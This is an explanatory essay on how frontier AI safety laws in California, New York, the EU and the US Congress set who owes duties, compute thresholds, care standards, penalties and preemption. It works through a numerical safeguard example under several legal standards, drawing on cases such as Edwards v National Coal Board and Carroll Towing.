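# How national AI safety duties are worded and scoped when lawmakers also want competitive industries

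## What a statutory safety duty consists of, and which laws are compared

Frontier AI safety laws are statutes that place duties on the developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. They are meant to prevent rare and very severe harm, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. The first such laws date from 2024 and 2025, and most of the governments that have passed or considered one also want their AI companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals. Lawmakers have seldom chosen openly between the two aims and have instead compromised in the drafting, through qualifying words, high thresholds, exemptions, late starting dates and low fines.

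The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have put a general duty of reasonable care on developers. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, as Gluck reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which contains no duty of care. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework (a document on how they will assess and reduce severe risks) and to report serious incidents to the state. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

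The competitiveness concern behind such changes is that testing, paperwork and audits cost money and delay releases, so a company under these duties may lose ground to rivals in China or another state that are free of them. For companies that sell nationwide, meeting several states' different rules adds to the cost. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the main federal bill, wants regulation that keeps pace "without undermining American innovation" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

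### The eight parts of a duty

A statutory safety duty has eight parts, and a drafter can loosen or tighten each of them separately. SB 53, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, settles them as follows:

1. Who owes the duty. The main obligations fall on a developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models owe a shorter report and must also report incidents.
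2. For which models. The law reaches general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.
3. Against which harms. The target is "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.
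4. How much the developer must do. It must write, publish and follow the framework, and report.
5. What is exempt. The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out, among other things, lawful activity of the federal government.
6. When the duty starts. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after Newsom signed it.
7. What a breach costs. The ceiling is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.
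8. Which other laws the duty displaces. SB 53 overrides city and county rules on the same subject from 2025 onward, and itself gives way to federal law.

Legislators bargain over these parts one by one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes made to Wiener's bill "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and added several exemptions and the override of local rules. Most of these changes don't show in the headline duty, which is to have a safety document and publish it.

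An invented clause shows how much hangs on each part:

> From 1 January 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million shall take reasonable care to prevent any model trained with more than 10^26 operations from causing more than 50 deaths in a single incident. This duty does not apply to work for the armed forces. A developer that breaches the duty is liable to a penalty of up to $1 million. No city may add to the duty.

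Changing a duty from "take reasonable care to prevent" to "publish a plan for preventing" lets a company comply fully with a poor plan. The duty still covers the same companies, models and deaths, but courts no longer decide whether the company was careful.

Now restore the original verb and change 10^26 to 10^25. The research group Epoch AI, which estimates how much computation went into well-known models, had three models above the higher figure in May 2026 and around fifteen more between the two, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. One digit in an exponent therefore takes the clause from three models to about eighteen, before the revenue test removes any. (These are outside estimates, and developers often keep the real numbers to themselves, so the count at the top is probably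 too low.)

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of a year's sales, while a penalty capped at 3% of revenue could reach $600 million. The company might well treat the smaller sum as a cost of doing business.

The last few words are the easiest to overlook. If Congress enacted the clause with "no state" in place of "no city", the federal duty would be just as strict, but the clause would override every stricter state law on the subject. Developers could then have weaker safety obligations overall when the new safety law took effect.

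A strong verb doesn't reliably indicate a strong law, because a mild duty with wide coverage and serious fines may change more behaviour than a strict duty that covers almost nobody.

### Training compute

The figure of 10^26 refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs in training a model. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

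training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters (10^12) on about 17 trillion tokens of text takes roughly 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 10^26, operations. The threshold in SB 53 is about the same.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is easily confused with computing speed because the abbreviation used for it, FLOPS, often stands for floating-point operations *per second*. Even CSIS expands it that way when describing thresholds that are totals. In SB 1047, the California Legislature set a separate threshold for each quantity. A covered model was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A computing cluster, whose operator had duties of its own, was a set of linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed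 would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At a more realistic 40% of its maximum, it would take about a month. A cluster ten times slower would take ten times as long, but the developer would owe the same duties.

Lawmakers also choose which computation counts toward the threshold. Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on additional data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. A base model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, but if its developer then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. A company also counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold, even though the total is still below it.

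Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, since a better training method can get more out of fewer operations, but it is practical for legislatures to use. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. The criteria, according to AGORA's copy of the text, are whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does fairly well on the first two, but less well on the third as long as developers keep their figures private.

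### Duties on results and duties on procedure

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most in the fourth part, how much the developer must do. Under a duty on results, the developer must achieve or prevent a specified outcome but can choose how. A developer meets a duty on procedure by taking the specified steps, whatever happens afterwards.

Suppose a large developer publishes a framework, follows it fully and releases a model. Someone later uses the model's expert help to spread a pathogen, and 200 people die. Under SB 53, the Attorney General would check whether the company had published the framework on its website, followed it, made honest public statements and filed its incident report on time. If it had done all four, it would not have breached the statute, though the victims' families could still sue under ordinary negligence law, which SB 53 does not change. Under SB 1047, the case would have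 depended on whether the company had been careful enough. A well-kept safety document would have counted in its favour but would not have settled the case.

Conversely, a company that releases a frontier model without publishing anything has broken SB 53 even if the model harms nobody, though it would not have breached a duty that covered only results.

A duty of reasonable care aims at an outcome, but a company that took proper care does not breach it if the harm occurs anyway. A strict duty on results would make the developer liable whenever the harm occurred, and neither California bill went that far.

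New York's legislature made the same change within a single bill. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed in June 2025 with a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As Botero and Zweifel-Keegan explain in *The new frontier*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment dropped the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls this perhaps the most significant change. The amended law is about transparency and reporting.

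Both states' laws retain a trace of the older approach. The legislative findings of SB 53 state that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and the amended New York text, on the New York State Senate's site, repeats this word for word. Findings explain why a legislature acted and can help a judge interpret an unclear provision, but no one can be fined for breaching them.

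A legislature worried about competitiveness has good reason to prefer procedural duties, because companies know in advance what compliance involves and roughly what it will cost. Under a duty of care, they must guess how a judge will assess their conduct years later. A procedural duty may change little for the leading companies, since major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, according to SB 53's findings. CSIS found that across the states, the most demanding bills failed and those that mirrored industry practice became law. But a procedural duty is only as good as the procedure, and a developer that writes its own can comply by following a thin framework to the letter.

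Several instruments mix the two. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The duty to mitigate concerns an outcome, but the Act gives little detail on how to achieve it, and a voluntary Code of Practice turns the broad duty into specific measures. The federal FRONTIER Act bill would require large developers to have a safety framework and an annual audit. For the very largest, it would add an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this body would also judge results, by deciding whether the developer's precautions reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

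### The instruments and their status

The laws and bills in this comparison do not all have the same legal force.

| Instrument | Kind | Key dates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU regulation, binding in all member states | Adopted June 2024; amended July 2026 | In force; some duties still to start |
| California SB 53 | State statute | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
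| New York RAISE Act | State statute | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State frontier-safety act | Approved by June 2026 | Approved |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | US federal bill | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Not law; under revision |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | National statute | Passed December 2024 | In force since January 2026 |
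| Japan, AI Promotion Act | National statute | Passed May 2025 | In force |
| China | Administrative rules on particular AI services | Generative AI measures of 2023, and later rules | In force; no single AI statute |
| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier models | – | No frontier statute |

The New York dates come from the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and from Botero and Zweifel-Keegan. Illinois matters to the comparison because its act requires third-party evaluation, a requirement that California and New York considered and dropped. Similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were at an earlier stage when CSIS closed its survey in June 2026.

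The FRONTIER Act is the least settled entry. It was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 and referred to two committees, according to the legislative tracking service LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By mid-November it had eleven co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the bill with Obernolte, is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, whereas the July text would have stopped states from imposing any new duties of this kind. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new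 Congress, where Democrats will hold both chambers.

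## How much safety the law demands: "reasonable", "proportionate" and "benefits outweigh risks"

A developer can nearly always make a model a little safer by spending more on testing, strengthening a filter or releasing the model more narrowly. A duty to prevent harm therefore needs a limit, which legislators usually set with one or two words. Some of those words come from older law on mines, ships and factories, where judges have given them fairly definite meanings.

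A legislature has five main standards to choose from, listed here from the strictest to the loosest:

1. An absolute prohibition. The developer must not create the risk at all, and cost is no excuse.
2. "So far as is reasonably practicable". The developer must take every available precaution unless it can show that the cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk removed.
3. Reasonable care. The developer must take the precautions that a careful developer would take. On the economic reading, these are the ones that cost less than the harm they can be expected to avert.
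4. Proportionality. The developer's effort must match the seriousness of the risk, with no set rate of exchange between the two.
5. Benefits outweigh risks. The developer may go ahead if the expected good from a release exceeds the expected harm, even if it could cheaply have made the release safer.

Proportionality is the hardest standard to rank, because a strict regulator could make it more demanding than reasonable care. SB 53's duty to follow one's own safety plan has no fixed rank, because the developer chooses how much safety the plan requires. Japan's duty to "endeavour" requires less than any of the five.

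### One safeguard under five standards

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of contributing to a $10 billion accident. A safeguard costing $100 million would cut the chance to 0.5%. The release should bring $5 billion in benefits with or without the safeguard.

expected saving = (1% − 0.5%) × $10 billion = $50 million

The safeguard costs twice what it can be expected to save.

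An absolute ban on releasing a model that carries this risk makes the calculation irrelevant. The developer may not release the model even with the safeguard, because a 0.5% chance remains. Legislators rarely impose such bans on a technology they want to keep. Senator Bernie Sanders, however, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

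British safety law mostly sets a standard one step below that, requiring safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". The leading case on the phrase concerns a coal mine. The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. As CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains, an owner could escape civil liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable. When part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a Mr Edwards, his widow sued. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, the National Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much.

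The widow won in the Court of Appeal, and Lord Justice Asquith's explanation in *Edwards v National Coal Board* is still the standard one. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner is excused only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", so a sacrifice somewhat larger than the benefit is not enough.

It is less clear how much larger than the benefit the cost must be. UKOPA (2025), the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on the factors that make a cost grossly disproportionate. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has no formula, but its staff use rules of thumb from a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. By these rules, a cost is grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times the benefit for risks to workers,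 more than twice the benefit for low risks to the public, or more than ten times the benefit for high risks to the public.

With a factor of 3, the developer must buy any safeguard that costs up to $150 million, including this one. A factor of 2 would lower the limit to $100 million, exactly what this safeguard costs, and a factor of 10 would raise it to $500 million. The developer could argue for 2 because an accident is unlikely, and the regulator could argue for 10 because an accident would harm so many people.

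Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and its best-known formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose from a New York pier after a tug's crew had adjusted her mooring lines. She struck a tanker, whose propeller holed her, and sank with her cargo. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours, and the court had to decide whether her owner shared the blame. Judge Learned Hand wrote that this depended on three quantities: the burden of taking a precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). The owner was negligent if

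B < P × L

and the court held that someone should have been aboard during working hours. When a precaution only lowers a probability, the P that matters is the amount by which it does so. Here that is half a percentage point, which gives $50 million. (Using the full 1% would give $100 million and make the safeguard look like a break-even purchase.) Since $100 million is more than $50 million, the formula does not require the safeguard. Judges treat the formula as a guide, and American juries usually hear only that the defendant had to act as a reasonably careful person would.

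Under a proportionality standard, the answer depends on what the regulator compares. A regulator who compared $100 million mainly with the $50 million saving might find it excessive, while one who compared it with the size of the possible accident might not. In EU law, where the idea is most developed, a public authority's measure must suit its aim, go no further than necessary and not impose an excessive burden. Drafters who apply "proportionate" to a company's own precautions want effort to rise with the severity and probability of the harm.

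The release easily passes the benefits test, because without the safeguard the expected harm is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, and the expected benefits are fifty times that. It would pass until the chance of an accident reached 50%. The benefits test compares releasing the model with not releasing it, whereas the cost formula and the gross-disproportion test compare releasing it with releasing a safer version. The safeguard's price therefore doesn't affect the result, and the test would not require the safeguard even if it cost $1 million instead of $100 million.

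| Standard | What the law compares | Must the developer buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute prohibition | Nothing: any risk is too much | No release, with or without it |
| So far as is reasonably practicable (factor 3) | $100 million with 3 × $50 million | Yes |
| Reasonable care (cost formula) | $100 million with $50 million | No |
| Proportionality | Effort with severity and probability | Unclear |
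| Benefits outweigh risks | $5 billion with $100 million | No, whatever it costs |

The order can reverse in unusual cases. A model with $80 million in expected benefits and $100 million in expected harm fails the benefits test, but a court that considered only whether the defendant had skipped any cost-justified safeguards might find that it hadn't. The court could in principle treat keeping the model off the market as a precaution, but negligence cases are usually about how the defendant did something, and less often about whether it should have done it at all.

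### What the figures leave out

The 1% is the weakest number in the example. Engineers can estimate how often a pressure vessel fails from the records of many vessels, but nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes involving frontier models. Suppose one team puts the chance of the accident at 0.2% and another at 5%, and both think the safeguard would halve it. The expected saving is then $10 million or $250 million. Under the cost formula, the safeguard is required on the 5% estimate but not on the 0.2% estimate, and the same is true under the gross-disproportion test with a factor of 3. A court that gave the two estimates equal weight would calculate an expected saving of $130 million and require the safeguard even under the cost formula, because the higher estimate accounts for most of the average. The release passes the benefits test on both estimates.

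With evidence this poor, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the rule in *Edwards*, the duty-holder must prove gross disproportion, so a developer that cannot show which team is right has no defence. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant must prove that the defendant was careless, so the claim fails for the same lack of evidence. A factor of 3 may therefore understate the difference between the two standards in AI cases.

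The figures also don't show who gains and who loses. The $5 billion may go to customers and shareholders and the $10 billion loss to people who never used the model, but the benefits test adds the two together. The legal formulas at least count harm to outsiders in full, which the company may not do in its own planning. If it has $2 billion in assets and no insurance, it could pay for only a fifth of the accident. The safeguard would then save it at most 0.5% of $2 billion, or $10 million, so left to itself it would not spend $100 million on the safeguard.

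Money is also a crude measure of an accident that kills people. If a regulator values a life at $10 million, the $10 billion could represent a thousand deaths, and many people would think a thousand deaths in one event worse than a thousand separate ones. British practice partly reflects this view. UKOPA tells duty-holders to consider the risk to society as a whole as well as to each individual.

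Delay is the difficult item on the cost side, and Asquith's "time or trouble" plainly includes it. Suppose the safeguard takes two months to build and the developer loses $300 million of sales to a rival. If the developer may count those sales, its sacrifice is $400 million, eight times the expected saving, and a factor of 3 no longer requires the safeguard. But the customers still get a model from the rival, so the public loses less than the company does. A government might give the lost sales more weight if the rival were foreign. *Edwards* offers little help here, because the defendant was a nationalised industry with hardly any competitors at home.

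### Reasonable assurance, reasonable care and unreasonable risk

Until August 2024, SB 1047 would have required a developer to give "reasonable assurance" that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill's term for mass-casualty and similarly severe events. Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high level of confidence, but not certainty. After AI companies objected, legislators replaced this requirement with a duty to take "reasonable care".

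An assurance is a claim about the model, so an honest developer cannot give one if the best available tests cannot rule out a 5% chance of disaster, however hard it has worked. The developer may still have taken reasonable care, because that standard concerns its conduct. The change mattered less than it might have because the bill also prohibited release at an unreasonable risk, as Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

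The final text of SB 1047 listed considerations for courts to use in judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, none of them conclusive. They included the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. That comparison would have tied the duty partly to industry practice. If no leading developer had bought the $100 million safeguard, a company that skipped it would have seemed in line with its peers. But American courts do not let an industry set its own standard outright. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another case about tugs, Hand held owners responsible for losses in a storm because their boats lacked working radio receivers, which few tug owners then supplied.

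New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, placed two duties of this kind on large developers. According to Gluck, a developer had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it could not deploy a model if doing so would create such a risk. The words "appropriate" and "unreasonable" both qualify the first duty. Gluck lists the second under the heading of strict liability, which normally means liability without fault.

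That label is only partly right. The rule was strict in that, as written, a developer could have broken the ban by misjudging its model, even honestly and carefully. But the ban applied only to *unreasonable* risk, which American tort law has long defined by weighing risk against usefulness. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs the usefulness of the act or of the particular way the person does it.

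The second half of that definition covers safeguards. In the example, releasing without the safeguard saves the developer $100 million and adds $50 million of expected harm, so the manner of release is probably not unreasonable, and New York's ban would probably have allowed it. If the safeguard cost only $10 million, leaving it out would save $10 million but add $50 million of expected harm, and the ban would apply even though the release as a whole brought $5 billion in benefits. The ban would have worked much like a duty of reasonable care, except that a developer's good intentions would have been less of an excuse.

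### Article 55 and the case the Commission lost

Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not use "reasonable" or "proportionate" in its central duty. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models) to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Of the duties the article lists, only the one on cybersecurity sets a level of protection, which must be "adequate". A literal reader might conclude that providers must keep mitigating until no risk is left.

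The EU's highest court has already rejected a similar reading of another safety law. A 1989 directive requires employers to ensure the safety and health of workers in every aspect related to their work, and according to its preamble, purely economic considerations should not override that aim. Britain added the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" when it wrote the duty into its own law. According to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, the European Commission objected in September 1997 that this qualifier left Britain short of what the directive required. The Commission eventually asked the European Court of Justice to declare that Britain had failed to meet its obligations.

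The Court rejected the Commission's case in June 2007. According to the case digest *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, it held that the employer's duty is general and does not specify any form of liability, and that member states need not make employers liable without fault. The Commission had not shown that the British qualifier fell short of what the directive requires.

The Commission lost because its argument was not clear enough or well enough supported by evidence, writes McDonald in the *New Law Journal*, who thought the Advocate General's opinion left room for another challenge. The result was therefore not a full victory for cost-benefit analysis. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, complained of the judgment's "more than usually Delphic obscurity". The judgment leaves open how far an employer may use expense as a defence.

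By analogy, a provider does not breach Article 55 merely because its model contributes to a disaster. But the analogy does not entitle the provider to refuse a safeguard because it costs more than it saves. Article 56, which governs codes of practice, comes closest to settling how much safety is required. It says measures for managing systemic risk must be "proportionate to the risks" and take account of their severity and probability. The article does not mention the provider's costs, so a developer facing a grave risk would find it hard to use "proportionate" as an excuse for doing little.

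The July 2025 Code of Practice repeats the principle and adds a decision rule. Companies that sign it commit to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable under criteria they set in advance, with a margin of safety. In the example, a company whose limit was a 0.5% chance of the accident would have to buy the safeguard, and might need further measures to leave a margin, while a company whose limit was 2% could do without it. How strict the Code is therefore depends largely on the limits companies choose, though the Commission can question them.

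### The FRONTIER Act's "acceptable levels"

The main federal bill in the United States is the only text in this comparison with a benefits test in its definitions. In the bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" means mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. If the benefits already outweigh the risk, no further mitigation is needed to reach the acceptable level. For example, a model with $50 billion in anticipated benefits would meet the test even if it were certain to cause a $10 billion accident.

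The definition also counts benefits more broadly than risks. It does not limit benefits by size or kind, or specify whose benefits count, so a developer could try to include its own revenue. The only risk that counts is "catastrophic risk", which has the same casualty and damage thresholds as in SB 53 and must likewise involve a single incident of a listed kind. A thousand separate frauds of $500,000 each would not count. The definition also does not say what a model's benefits should be compared against, so a developer could claim all of them even if a rival's model already offers most of them.

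Regulators have good reason to consider benefits as well as risks. A model that helps researchers find new treatments may prevent more deaths than it causes, and a regulator who looked only at the risks would block it. Drug regulators accept dangerous medicines for the same reason. With medicines, though, an official body decides using evidence from trials, and the patient who takes the risk is usually the person the drug may cure.

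Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects mainly to who weighs the benefits against the risks. The advocacy group argues that the bill "leaves AI companies to perform a cost-benefit analysis" on releasing a high-risk model, although they have a strong incentive to release it. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, emphasises that an outside, licensed verifier judges whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate, and that Congress avoids fixing today's technical standards in law.

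Both describe real parts of the bill. Developers of every size decide for themselves whether to deploy, but their frameworks must explain how they review their own risk assessments before releasing a model or using it internally. The benefits test comes in at a different point. Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls it the benchmark for the verifier's assessment, and only "very large" developers need a verifier. For large developers below that threshold, an auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, and no outsider has to apply the benefits test.

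Even the largest developers can launch a model without the verifier's approval. The verifier assesses their precautions against the test and must report at least every six months. If it finds the precautions inadequate and recommends corrections, the developer has fourteen days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them. Punishable violations under the bill include failing to hire a verifier, denying it access and failing to file these responses, but not falling short of the acceptable level. The bill lets the Commerce Department narrow this gap by making rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and the department could also suspend a model that posed an *imminent* catastrophic risk. Otherwise, Americans for Responsible Innovation is right that the company decides.

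Verifiers have reason to be strict, because one can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to fall below the acceptable level, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Yet the verifier has to judge benefits as well as dangers. Applicants for a licence must set out their methods for assessing frameworks, governance, monitoring and mitigation, but the bill does not mention a method for estimating benefits. The developer will usually know most about the benefits, and has reason to be optimistic about them.

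### The Senate's duty of care

Senators have discussed returning to something closer to SB 1047. On 11 September 2026, Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* described a possible "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models. The negotiators were Senate Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. One Senate aide said companies would have to make preventing catastrophic risks a goal of product design.

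Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described the same duty differently. The commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) noted that the negotiators had published no text.

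The two descriptions could produce quite different laws. A duty about design goals might require little beyond good faith, because a company can have the goal of preventing a catastrophe and pursue it badly. A duty to take reasonable steps would draw on established negligence law, and under the cost formula it would not require the $100 million safeguard. The commerce secretary's power to demand proof could make this duty stricter. If failing to produce convincing proof were a breach, uncertainty would count against the developer, much as it did against a British mine owner. If the demand only started an investigation, the government would still have to prove carelessness in court.

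In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On 4 December, AP reported that Congress still had no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into final legislation. The leading proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting. Only the safety standards would require Congress or a regulator to decide how safe a model has to be.

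## Duties to write, publish and follow one's own safety plan

California and New York let each developer set the level of safety in its own published framework. The state can seek a penalty if the developer departs from that framework, whereas a company that ignored one of the earlier voluntary policies mostly risked embarrassment.

### What SB 53 requires

According to AGORA's copy of the act, the framework must describe how a large developer approaches ten subjects. Four lead up to the decision to release a model: the capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards for those levels, the review of both before release or extensive in-house use, and the use of outside assessors. The other six are the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to critical safety incidents, internal governance, the risks of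 in-house use, the use of recognised standards, and revisions to the framework.

The word "approaches" weakens the duty, because a developer must describe its approach to outside assessment but nothing in the act stops it from choosing to have none. It must also define capability thresholds, but it may set them as high as it likes. Gluck points out that neither California nor New York explicitly requires any particular test. SB 53 also left out testing disclosures that earlier proposals had included, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

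The developer may redact whatever it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, so a reader may learn that a threshold exists but not what it is. The developer must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act sets no standard for the justification and does not require an official to approve the change.

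Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card, the technical document that companies already issue with a new model, meets this requirement if it contains the same information. Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risks from in-house use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's records law.

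The act also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that tested carefully and missed a danger would probably be exempt, but sincerity alone would probably not protect one that called its model harmless without testing it.

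No such exception protects a developer that fails to follow its framework. Suppose a company promises to test every month whether its models can help with biological weapons, and misses a month through an honest scheduling mistake. It has breached the act, although the penalty depends on how severe the violation is. If it had promised to test "as appropriate", the Attorney General would struggle to prove any breach. Company lawyers will therefore know that a precise promise is riskier than a vague one.

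Most of what a developer promises in its framework happens inside the company, where outsiders can't check it. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

### What New York copied and changed

Gluck compared the bill that amended New York's RAISE Act with California's SB 53 and found that the contents of the framework, the annual review, the 30-day rule and the transparency report are nearly identical. New York requires developers to describe how they "handle" each subject, while California uses the word "approach". Gluck thinks "handle" may imply more action and less description, but doubts that the difference matters in practice.

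The larger changes concern what surrounds the framework:

- Large developers must file a statement with New York's Department of Financial Services naming their owners and contacts, renew it every two years and share the cost of running the programme.
- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, against 15 days in California.
- The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) as well as a penalty. SB 53 itself provides only for penalties.
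- Employees get no whistleblower protection from the act.

New York's regulators can also make rules on how the act applies, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. If the New York power covers the contents of frameworks, regulators could raise the standard without a new statute.

### When a rival moves ahead

A developer's framework might forbid releasing a model until an outside team has spent eight weeks trying to misuse it. If a rival released a comparable model with little testing, the developer could cut the eight weeks to two. Under SB 53, the developer would then have to meet only the two-week requirement, because the act requires a company to follow its current framework but sets no minimum level of safety for that framework and doesn't bar the company from lowering it. The developer would have to publish the revised framework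 with a justification, but a competitor's lead would apparently be enough.

The text leaves room for a dispute over timing. If the company posts the new version three weeks after the release, its website will still show the eight-week promise on the day the model comes out. The company would argue that it was following the modified framework and that its 30 days had not run out. The Attorney General could answer that only a published framework counts, and that leaving the old one up misled the public.

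Some duties stay where they were. The developer still has to cover the ten subjects, can't undo a breach it committed under the old version, and remains subject to negligence law. (If someone later used the model to kill, the victims' lawyers would surely produce the eight-week version to show what the company once thought prudent.)

Anthropic made a change of this kind in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the new version also has no threshold for cyberattacks. The previous version listed the category but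 left its threshold undecided.

It is less clear that the revision changed Anthropic's duty under California law. In December 2025 the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. On that view, the pause pledge was never enforceable under the act, and Anthropic could drop it without a statutory justification. The Attorney General could reply that the act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, whatever the company calls them. If Anthropic's view is right, a developer can keep its strongest promises in a document it has no statutory duty to follow, although the ban on misleading statements would still cover what it said there.

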